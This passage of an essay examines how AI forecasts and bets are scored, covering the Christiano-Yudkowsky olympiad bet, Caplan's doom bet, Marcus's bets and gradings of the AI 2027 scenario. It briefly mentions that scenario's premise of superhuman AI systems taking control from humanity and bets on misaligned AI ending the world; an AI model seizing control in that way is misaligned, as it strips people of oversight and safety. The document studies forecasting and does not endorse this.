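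Jotto999's defence is sound but limited. A few clear failures can refute a claim to be reliably ahead of everyone else, even though a few successes can't establish it. Garfinkel's examples are therefore a valid reply to such a claim, but he chose them because they were failures, and readers who treat them as a measure of Yudkowsky's accuracy make the mistake Jotto999 warned about.

### Asking for forecasts now

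Several participants in both discussions wanted more explicit forecasts, whatever they thought of Yudkowsky. One reader of *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* observed that people who have thought about a subject for years and taken a confident public position have a strong incentive to stick to it, and that on a speculative subject they can always produce another argument. Explicit forecasts weaken this incentive because events can show that a person was wrong. Another reader stressed that Yudkowsky's lack of recent checkable forecasts was a lack of evidence for his superior skill, not evidence that he was wrong.

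Christiano found the attempt to settle the 2008 debate from its transcripts mostly unproductive. He thought it reinforced Jotto999's point that people should predict something about the world if they want such discussions to change anyone's beliefs. Yudkowsky had given Christiano similar advice in a comment that Jotto999 quotes, telling him he could start building a reputation by stating what he found "bold and predictable about the next 5 years". Jotto999 remarked that Yudkowsky had no record of such predictions himself.

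This advice was hard to follow even for two people who disagreed strongly. Christiano offered several questions on which he thought he and Yudkowsky should differ, but they agreed on only one bet, about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky 16%. Christiano would have preferred questions more central to their dispute, and he expected the result to be mostly noise.

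## Bets between people who disagree about AI

In a bet, two people make explicit forecasts about the same event and stake money or reputation on them, so neither gains by merely sounding certain. They have to agree on the wording beforehand, which prevents many later arguments.

A bet reveals less about what someone believes than a published probability does. Suppose Ann will pay Ben $20 if no AI passes some exam by next year, and Ben will pay Ann $80 if one does. Ann profits on average if the chance of a pass is above 20%, and Ben does if it is below. The bet shows which side of 20% each of them is on, but Ann might believe 25% or 95%, and Ben 19% or almost zero. Even this assumes that both care only about the money, since someone who wants publicity may accept worse odds.

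Christiano and Yudkowsky avoided this problem by publishing their probabilities and staking only their reputations. They had much more trouble finding a question.

### The search for a question

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued online about whether AI would transform the world gradually or suddenly. Yudkowsky expected life to go on much as usual until the world abruptly began to end. Christiano expected AI to bring in more and more money for years first. He found it hard to believe that a project costing $1 billion would suddenly earn $100 billion a year, let alone that a cheaper one would take over the world.

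Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including whether measurable trends would break, where AI profits would come from, how fast spending on AI would grow, and how far DeepMind was ahead of its rivals. Yudkowsky replied that they would both forecast the next few years by extending existing trends, so they would mostly agree until the sudden change came. He was also less interested in quantities such as investment. He wanted Christiano to publish five-year predictions first, so that he could object to any he disagreed with.

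Christiano thought his view of AGI rested on beliefs that should also help him forecast the near future. If Yudkowsky's view did not help with such forecasts, that was an important difference between them, and Yudkowsky could not fairly claim five years later that the world had looked as he said it would.

Christiano and Yudkowsky came close to a bet on romantic chatbots. Christiano would have been fairly surprised if these earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky leaned towards the chatbots getting there first, but he suspected that they had already passed $1 billion in China, and that existing self-driving cars could reach $10 billion if somebody built new cities around them. Neither knew the current figures, and they made no bet.

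Yudkowsky also named outcomes that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. One was that somebody would spend $10 trillion training a single AI model. Christiano didn't expect that either, at least until the world had faced the danger from misaligned AI. Another was that the world economy would double within four years before the world ended. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

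### The terms

They finally disagreed about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for high-school students. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems worth seven points each. Researchers had publicly challenged others to build an AI that could win a gold medal. Christiano, a former contestant, at first thought this was well over five years away, but he raised his estimate of the odds after looking up past problems and the scores that had earned medals.

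In February 2022 Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the forecasts.

| Claim | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 olympiad can win gold at it within the contest's time limits | 8% | 16% |
| An AI can solve the hardest problem under the same conditions | 4% | No forecast |

The sixth problem normally counted as the hardest, with exceptions for certain subjects. Christiano gave about a 20% chance to a silver or bronze medal, which would earn Yudkowsky no credit. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%". Christiano invited him to name a higher figure, which would have earned him more credit for a gold medal and lost him more without one. Yudkowsky did not name one, so Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

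The public challenge also required developers to release their AI as open source before the contest. Yudkowsky had objected that this requirement could make the prediction fail even if the technical ability existed, and Christiano's version left it out.

The deadline remained ambiguous because Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano's terms required an AI built before the July contest. Christiano wrote in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money market on Manifold, that he preferred his own wording but wouldn't have thought it crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory on a later attempt at the 2025 problems. He would have given that looser version about a 10% chance.

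In the same comment, written before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained how he would judge an entry. Only complete solutions would count. The developers had to choose their system before seeing the problems, and they could not run it a hundred times and report only the best attempt. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

### The 2025 olympiad

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google's AI scored 28 of 42 points, which was silver-medal standard, but it took longer than the contest allows. Shortly before the 2025 olympiad, the probability on the Manifold market that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by the end of the year was 45%.

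In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that each company's experimental language model solved the first five problems within the students' time limits and scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. The president of the olympiad confirmed Google's score. OpenAI had not entered officially, so it asked three former medalists to grade each proof and counted a score only when they agreed.

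The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance. He pointed out that students would do far better if they had more time, or if their team leader could pick the best of several solutions. Christiano's rules dealt with some of these concerns, but outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that it had followed similar rules.

A reader of Christiano's post reported that the Manifold market had resolved yes and that Christiano had confirmed the result. The market required only one of the two to acknowledge the result, so its resolution doesn't establish that Yudkowsky did too. In an earlier comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Yudkowsky said he expected the two of them to work out how the debate had settled and hoped they would write it up. He had little reason to dispute the outcome, since he had given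 it a higher probability than Christiano had.

Neither model solved the sixth problem, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's procedure. His 4% forecast therefore did well, but Yudkowsky gave no forecast to compare it with.

The open-source requirement would have reversed the result, because neither company had released its model. Another Manifold market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*, required only that some outsiders be able to use the AI, and it resolved to no.

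### How much credit Yudkowsky earned

The likelihood ratio for an AI winning gold is 0.16/0.08, or 2 to 1 in favour of Yudkowsky's forecast. A reader who began with even odds between his forecast and Christiano's should now give Yudkowsky's a probability of 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to 1 in favour of Christiano's forecast, and the same reader would have given it a probability of 52%.

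Christiano described these amounts as one bit of credit for Yudkowsky or an eighth of a bit for himself, where one bit means a doubling of the odds. A reader converted them into equivalent stakes. If each man started with 1,000 units of play money, Christiano would risk about 333 and Yudkowsky about 37. Yudkowsky would then have twice as much money as Christiano after a gold medal, and Christiano would be about 8% ahead without one.

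Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's, but neither was good on this question. Their Brier scores were 0.71 and 0.85, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One reader of the original post had said 30%, and Christiano believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a higher probability than Yudkowsky's 16%. The result therefore gives no reason to think that Yudkowsky foresaw progress in mathematics better than the field did.

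Christiano first suggested that people who trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight if he won. A reader objected that this was far too strong because neither man had spent much time on the question, and proposed increasing Yudkowsky's weight by about 5%. Christiano largely agreed. The 2-to-1 ratio compares one forecast from each man, made after perhaps a few hours' thought. It would apply in full to their general views of AI only if their forecasts had followed entirely from those views.

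Christiano expected the result of his bet with Yudkowsky to be mostly noise. He called the question a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and both men were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems by machine. His belief that progress is smooth in crowded, valuable fields barely applied, because companies had invested little in the problem and there was hardly any trend to extend.

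He said a gold medal might still raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. The increases would be somewhat smaller if the AI could not solve the hardest problems. These are changes in his beliefs about the world, and they would have been reasonable whoever had won the bet.

The choice of problems added more noise. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the AI research group Epoch AI, notes that the contest usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 it had five easy or medium ones and one that was extremely hard. Earlier systems could already solve problems as difficult as the first five, so Epoch AI considered the medal mainly an advance in reliability. In a comment on Christiano's post, a former silver medalist had warned that in a favourable year an AI might score 35 points without being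 close to solving the sixth problem. If Epoch AI is right, the result that counted in Yudkowsky's favour looks more like gradual progress than a sudden leap.

Christiano later wrote that such bets could easily hurt both parties' reputations. People who bet without long preparation know that their position probably has flaws they haven't noticed. It is easier for critics to bring up a lost bet than for the winner to boast about a won one. There is also adverse selection, because an opponent will choose the question on which a person seems most wrong. Christiano thought this had happened to him, because Yudkowsky had picked his most extreme estimate, in a field where Christiano's own experience as a contestant had led him to overrate the difficulty. But he did not blame the whole error on this, since progress in mathematics had also been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

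### Bets on the end of the world

Yudkowsky made a very different bet with Bryan Caplan (2017), the economist whose betting record Luu had scored at 100%. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky must pay him back $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on that date.

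In a bet on the end of the world, the optimist has to pay in advance because a pessimist who is right can't collect afterwards. Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that the pessimist gets extra money to spend before the end, and the optimist gets back more than he paid if the end doesn't come. Greg Colburn later accepted the same terms, taking $250 from Caplan and agreeing to pay him $500 in 2030 if the world hasn't ended.

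The economist Scott Sumner pointed out in a comment that the arrangement is financially a loan. Doubling $100 in 13 years takes an annual return of 5.5% above inflation, and Caplan saw the bet mainly as a prediction that real interest rates would stay below that. A bank loan also goes unpaid if the world ends, so anyone who can borrow from a bank at a real rate below 5.5% should prefer the bank, whatever they believe about AI. Someone who needs money and can't borrow that cheaply should prefer Caplan's offer, even if they are certain they will have to repay him. Yudkowsky's acceptance therefore puts no useful limit on his probability of doom.

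We can infer a little more about Caplan from the bet. If he could have earned 2% a year above inflation elsewhere, his $100 would have grown to about $129 by 2030. Lending the $100 to Yudkowsky pays better on average only if the chance of repayment is above 65%, so Caplan must have put the chance of doom by 2030 below 35%. His published opinion that the worry is fanciful is much more informative than the bet.

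Yudkowsky warned readers not to take the bet as a strong statement of belief. He had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one that AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and one that Donald Trump would not be elected, while Caplan kept winning. He joked that he wanted to exploit Caplan's winning streak to save the world. But he conceded that people might draw conclusions from his feeling that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for.

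Winning the bet cannot improve Yudkowsky's reputation either, because nobody would be alive to credit him. Caplan can add another win to his record if humans are alive in 2030.

A commenter on Caplan's post described a bet that partly avoids this. He said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky would owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody created a misaligned superintelligent AI and the world survived. People would be alive to settle the bet in that case, and the outcome would count heavily against Yudkowsky's view. Ignoring interest, the terms favour Yudkowsky only if the chance of that outcome is below 1%. However, he also keeps the $10 if nobody ever builds such an AI, which would not show that he was right about the danger.

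### Gary Marcus's bets

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that current methods will not soon produce AGI. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029, with a list of tasks as the test. Musk did not take up the offer. A refusal is weak evidence of what someone believes, since a busy or very rich person has many other reasons to ignore a bet.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed to a bet with Marcus in December 2024. It lists ten tasks, ranging from following the plot of a new film to making discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. As of October 2026, the deadline is more than a year away.

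Judged by the money alone, Brundage's side is worth taking only if AI has more than a 91% chance (20,000/22,000) of doing eight tasks. Marcus's side is worth taking at any lower probability, so an enthusiast who put the chance at 85% could have made the same bet as Marcus. If Marcus wins, readers will learn that 91% was probably too high, but very little about whether his own doubts were justified.

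Combining ten tasks in one bet also loses information, because Brundage will lose whether AI can do seven of them or none. If both men had published a probability for each task, their forecasts could have been compared on all ten, although the outcomes would be closely related.

### When a bet is informative

We learn most from a bet about which of two people is the better forecaster when their probabilities are far apart. The table shows the average number of independent questions needed to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the better forecaster, assuming that forecaster always gives the true probability.

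| The two forecasts | Ratio if the event happens | Ratio if it does not | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% and 16% | 2 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 87 to 107 |
| 40% and 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 37 |
| 30% and 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 9 |
| 10% and 90% | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 2 |

The first row gives a range because the answer depends on which forecaster is right. Christiano and Yudkowsky would have needed about a hundred questions like the olympiad one, but found only one in months of trying. Christiano wanted more bets, and would have liked Yudkowsky to make the surprising prediction. They looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve before the end of the world.

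Questions closer to the real disagreement tend to take longer to settle. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a dispute over whether AI will change the global economy dramatically or take effect slowly over decades, as electricity did. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if at least one of several dramatic changes has plausibly happened by the end of 2044, one of which involves world output reaching four times an earlier level. The bet tests what the two men disagree about, but Caplan is both a party to it and its judge, and readers may have to wait 18 years for the result.

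## Dated public predictions about AI and how they were graded

Some people publish dated predictions about AI on their own initiative, rather than in response to a bet or an organizer's questions. They choose the subjects and usually mix numbers with narrative, and someone grades the predictions later. Grading them takes less guesswork than grading old essays because they have dates, but many still lack a probability and a rule for deciding whether they came true.

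Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, wrote the best-known dated public predictions about AI. In *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*, published more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Kokotajlo (2021) described how AI might develop in each year up to 2026. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and so on. He and several colleagues used a similar method for "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025. In it, a leading company uses AI to speed up its own research, and during 2027 this produces superhuman systems able to take control from humanity.

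### Grading the 2021 scenario

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) gives one outside reader's grades for every prediction about 2022 to 2024. The reader's printed totals for the two weaker categories are 8 and 6, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.

| Year | Totally correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Totally incorrect | Share totally correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
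| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The share of predictions graded correct falls for later years, which is expected because each year's story builds on the one before. Excluding the ambiguous cases would raise the overall share to 73%.

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through Kokotajlo's scenario with him and called it "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo had written that by 2025 companies would be less excited about making models bigger than about letting them run longer before answering, in organized groups he called "bureaucracies". This is a fair description of today's AI agents. He had also predicted that AI revenue in 2023 would cover training costs of more than $100 million and that AI assistants would become practical in 2026, and Collier counts both predictions as correct.

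Other predictions failed. Kokotajlo expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse, and he overestimated how quickly companies could build new chip factories. He also expected a flood of AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet, so that Western liberals and conservatives would be using different technology by 2026. Neither he nor Collier thinks this happened.

Some predictions were right about what would happen but wrong about how. Kokotajlo expected capable agents in 2025 and thought companies would get them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Agents did arrive, but companies had trained them on mathematics, programming and web research. A grader who looks only at the result would give the prediction full credit. Someone deciding how far to trust Kokotajlo's account of the next few years should give it less, because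 that account depends on his understanding of how one advance leads to another.

A prediction without numbers can be hard to grade even when it seems to have clearly failed. Kokotajlo first told Collier that his predictions about propaganda had basically been wrong. He then said the effect might be exactly as large as he had predicted without anyone realizing it, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. He eventually agreed that he was probably wrong. He also said his predictions about chip factories were "insufficiently quantitative" for anyone to judge how wrong they were.

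Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, was more generous than the outside reader. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he says Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists exceptions. Kokotajlo had predicted US restrictions on chip exports to China for 2024 and the first AI win over people at Diplomacy for 2025, but both happened in 2022, and the propaganda he predicted did not materialize. Alexander had a reason to praise the old scenario, because he was introducing a new one with Kokotajlo as lead author. But he was also judging the story's general direction, while the outside reader graded each prediction.

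### How a story can be wrong

A detailed scenario will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. If each of 35 independent predictions has a 90% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them will is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%. Kokotajlo told Collier that a full story is much less likely to be true than a few targeted claims. He writes such stories because working through the details can reveal that an outcome is more or less plausible than it first seemed.

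Kokotajlo did not assign probabilities to his individual predictions. In the original text, he said only that he knew of no trajectory that was as detailed and clearly more plausible. In places he found his own story implausible but could think of nothing better. An event can be the most likely of ten possibilities and still have only a 20% chance. If he predicted such an event and it did not happen, the miss is weak evidence about his judgment, but the table marks it the same as a miss on something he was sure of.

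Kokotajlo expected the real world to diverge quickly from his story. He challenged anyone who later held this against him to show a more accurate trajectory of their own, written in 2021 and just as detailed. This is a reasonable baseline to ask for, and it protects people who commit themselves from critics who never do. But hardly anyone wrote such a trajectory, so the challenge protects a bad scenario almost as well as a good one. A critic who wrote only three sentences in 2021, all of them correct, would also fail the test for lack of detail.

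### The pace of progress in AI 2027

AI 2027 contains more numbers than the earlier scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the 2025 part of their own scenario by estimating how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, rather than counting hits and misses. A pace of 1 means that the quantity is moving as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast.

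The valuation of the leading AI company shows how this works. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025, and $500 billion in October. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June. Reality therefore took about six months to cover a distance that the scenario covered in two, and

pace = 2 months / 6 months ≈ 0.33.

Whole months are too imprecise for such a short period, because the same calculation gives anything from 0.28 to 0.49 depending on the exact days in June and October. Eli Lifland, the scenario's co-author, later cited 0.44.

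Other measures gave very different results. The leading company's annualized revenue (its current revenue scaled to a full year) reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.

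The forecast for AI's coding "time horizon" got two grades. The research organization METR estimates this horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At 80% reliability, the horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' 2025 model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published. The grades differ because the authors drew the published curve incorrectly. Readers in April 2025 could see only that curve, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the forecast as stated, while 1.04 may better reflect the authors' underlying view.

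Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated an overall pace of about 65% by averaging the measures within categories and then across them. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, which they considered less central. They chose the method that made their scenario look worse, which counts in their favour as graders.

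They also worked out what a 65% pace would mean for the rest of the scenario, in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. That year starts about 21 months after April 2025 and ends about 33 months after it. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so at a constant pace the same developments would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and their adjusted dates were mid-2028 to mid-2030.

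### What the average hides

Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the 65% figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The scenario depends above all on "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, and the authors' own estimate of the pace of uplift was only 17%. If AI does not accelerate its own development, the second half of the scenario can't happen as written, even if revenue closely matches the forecast.

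Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% came mainly from correcting their starting point. To illustrate with invented numbers, they might have believed in April 2025 that AI was multiplying research speed by 1.20, and predicted 1.40 by the end of the year, but now think the true values were 1.05 and 1.23. The multiplier would then have risen by 0.03 from the old starting point, which is 15% of the predicted pace, but by 0.18 from the corrected one, which is 90%. This is a good defence of their view of the trend, but they also concede that they had misjudged how much AI was already speeding up research. That quantity matters most to their argument, and nobody can observe it directly even now.

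Later in 2026 the authors graded the scenario again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace of progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's, depending on the measures and the averaging, and uses 75% to project future dates. Part of the increase is real, because revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario. But the authors had also dropped the late-2025 predictions about computing power and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one on SWE-bench, where progress had been very slow compared with the scenario. They had also split uplift into two measures. The higher percentage alone therefore doesn't show that AI progress sped up between the gradings.

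The largest error in the new grading was about public concern over AI, which had not grown according to a survey. The authors wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but forecasters rarely question a measure that has just confirmed their prediction. They accepted other misses without such doubts. For mid-2026, the scenario has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and giving priority to acquiring computing power, and they did not think this had happened.

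### Grading a path that its authors did not expect

The summary of AI 2027, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the scenario a "best guess" about what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like. One of the scenario's authors later wrote, in a reply to *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), that it was roughly his "80th percentile aggressiveness prediction", meaning he thought there was about a one-in-five chance that events would move that fast or faster. Many readers of the summary would instead conclude that the authors thought 2027 was the most likely date.

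Someone with that view would expect a pace below 100% of the scenario's. Lifland's own median date for superhuman coders was 2030, while the scenario has them in March 2027. Reaching them in 2030 would take 57 to 68 months instead of the scenario's 23, an average pace of 34% to 40%. The 65% pace in 2025 was therefore slower than the scenario's but faster than Lifland's median would imply if the pace were constant. He still moved his median to the early 2030s that year, which makes sense only if he expected the pace to fall or had changed his mind about how much remained to be done.

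The scenario's pace is therefore separate from its authors' accuracy. Scoring the authors would require the probabilities they gave to different dates, which they have published and revised. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median slipped to late 2029 during 2025, and that he and Lifland then both shortened their forecasts by about a year and a half in April 2026. None of these dates has arrived, so nobody can score the forecasts yet.

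### Self-grading and outside checks

Kurzweil gave his own predictions a score of 94%, while outside volunteers gave them 42% or less, so readers have reason to distrust anyone who grades their own predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded themselves much more strictly. They noted that one passage about how companies train models was already true when they published it and was easy to predict. They admitted that the race between American companies was closer than they had predicted, with a lead of up to two months instead of three to nine. They were more lenient about a passage that described coding agents taking instructions through Slack and Teams. They doubted that this was especially common, but judged the "spirit" of the prediction correct because people were letting agents work more independently.

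Outside checks have not produced a lower grade. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that essentially everything the scenario predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and described reality as "weeks, not months" behind. A one-month delay is long for a scenario that was then only five months old. If five months of predicted events take six months to happen, the pace is 0.83, and at that rate the events of December 2027 would happen around July 2028.

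An AI consultant in Hamburg with no connection to the authors has tracked 53 of the scenario's predictions in *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026). By April 2026, 14 had come true, three were ahead of schedule, ten were on track, four were behind, 13 were "emerging" and nine were not yet testable. The consultant reports that 27 of the 53, or 51%, were confirmed, ahead or on track. The share rises to 87% if the emerging and untestable predictions are excluded. The consultant also writes that most predictions about AI's abilities were running behind, though only four of all 53 are marked that way. Some late ones may be among the 13 marked "emerging".

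These two checks are not fully independent of the authors. The consultant used the authors' grading as a reference point and hopes the tracker will create a sense of urgency about AI safety. Even the criticism in Second Thoughts relied on the authors' estimate of uplift.

The tracker's grades also depend on which passage an event is matched to. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, an ability that had emerged from general training in programming and reasoning. The consultant compared Mythos with "Agent-2", a model that the scenario places in early 2027, and concluded that the prediction had come true almost a year early. But the scenario's remark that training for code also produces a good hacker is about "Agent-1", in late 2025, and FutureSearch quotes that passage when discussing the same report. Compared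 with Agent-1, Mythos was a few months late.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had helped with the timelines forecast for AI 2027, and its own forecast was more cautious than the scenario's. After a year it moved its median for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031, impressed by parallels between the story and the news. In the scenario, a company sidelines employees who sympathize with AI safety. In the news, the Pentagon declared all of Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop certain limits on the use of its models. In its update, FutureSearch admits that a story is hard to evaluate because nobody can measure how many details were right or how close they came. The Anthropic case supports a general expectation that AI safety would become politically suspect, but as a forecast of a specific event, the scenario was wrong about the actor, the target and the year.

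### Sceptics and other public lists

Sceptics can publish dated predictions too, and graders should treat them the same way. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, written by a sceptic, predicts that by the end of that year AI will not outperform most programmers or AI researchers, will not substantially speed up software projects, and will have taken many jobs in only a few fields. Its prediction that nobody will be making video games of 2025 quality in a single month by July 2027 is easy to check because it directly contradicts AI 2027. Others are as vague as anything in the scenarios. "Substantially" has no threshold, and people could argue indefinitely over whether language models are still "very stupid".

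If most of these predictions come true, the sceptic will have a good record, and so will at least one AI 2027 author, who replied that he agreed with most of the list as a description of the median case. He disagreed about a few items, such as whether AI would still be unable to tell a new and funny joke.

The same development can also count for one forecaster and against another who shares his general outlook. AI companies' revenue grew faster than AI 2027 predicted. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness", which also expects very rapid progress, sketched revenue of about $100 billion a year. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* does not count revenue as a success because it was well short of that figure. The grader judged Aschenbrenner wrong to claim that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead, since Chinese models were only three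 to six months behind. His claim that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 was still open.

Regular lists of predictions build a longer record than a single scenario. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partly right ones. Publishing every verdict prevents the cherry-picking that weakened Garfinkel's list, but the 48% is hard to interpret without a baseline.

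*2025 in AI predictions* collects other people's predictions and grades those whose deadlines have passed. One person expected an AI to score 75% on a very hard test called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2%, so the verdict is "false". Another thought a disaster costing billions or killing hundreds seemed likely that year, "from what I can tell", and the verdict is "likely false", with no allowance for the hedge.

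Even rough probabilities help readers check whether a forecaster is well calibrated. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers five areas, including video games, logistics and mathematics. For each, it names one task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If the forecaster is well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and about one of the five harder ones. If AI manages all ten, the forecaster was too cautious about progress. Without the probabilities, the same result would look like a perfect score.

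### Carlini's questionnaire

Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, tried to get many people to make scorable predictions. He had noticed that people with confident opinions about AI tend to make claims that nothing can refute, such as "AIs can never reason", and avoid testable ones, such as that an AI will never beat a human at Go. He wrote roughly 30 questions. For half, respondents give the probability of an event, and for the rest they give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. They can share a permanent link to their answers. They can also receive an email every January from 2026 to 2030 reminding them what they said, which deals with the memory problem that Fischhoff and Beyth found.

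Range forecasts can reveal overconfidence after relatively few questions. Suppose someone gives 90% ranges for 15 independent questions. If each range really has a 90% chance of containing the answer, there is only a 6% chance that 11 or fewer will contain it. If the ranges are too narrow and each has only a 70% chance, the probability of that result is 70%. A result of 11 or fewer is therefore more than 12 times as likely if the forecaster is overconfident in this way.

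Counting catches alone would reward absurdly wide ranges. Statisticians correct for this with an interval score, where lower is better. For a 90% range it is

score = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the answer falls outside it.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualized revenue of $30.4 billion. A forecaster who had given a range of $10 billion to $20 billion would score 218, which is the width of the range (10) plus 20 times the distance by which it missed (10.4). A range of $5 billion to $50 billion would score 45. A range of zero to $1 trillion would also contain the answer but would score 1,000.

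Carlini lets people skip any question and stay anonymous. This makes it easier to take part but harder to compare respondents, and readers can't check the forecasts of a public figure who stayed anonymous.

### The AI Digest surveys

The website AI Digest surveyed people on what would happen in AI during 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the 421 respondents came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, above 10%.

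| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
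| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey's median forecast was very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench and too low on Cybench. Its largest errors were about effects outside the laboratory. Respondents greatly overestimated public concern, as AI 2027 did. They also predicted about half the actual revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. Even with the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, a forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

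Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The medians' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, almost entirely because of the 30% forecast. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be graded because OpenAI removed that category from its framework.

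Because all 421 respondents answered the same questions, the survey could rank them. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th. Their high ranks suggest that skill mattered, but Epoch AI mentions them as examples of respondents with strong credentials, and may have thought of them because they did well. The survey also had only about ten usable questions, several of them closely related, so luck must have decided many of the ranks. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, who were ahead by no more than chance could explain.

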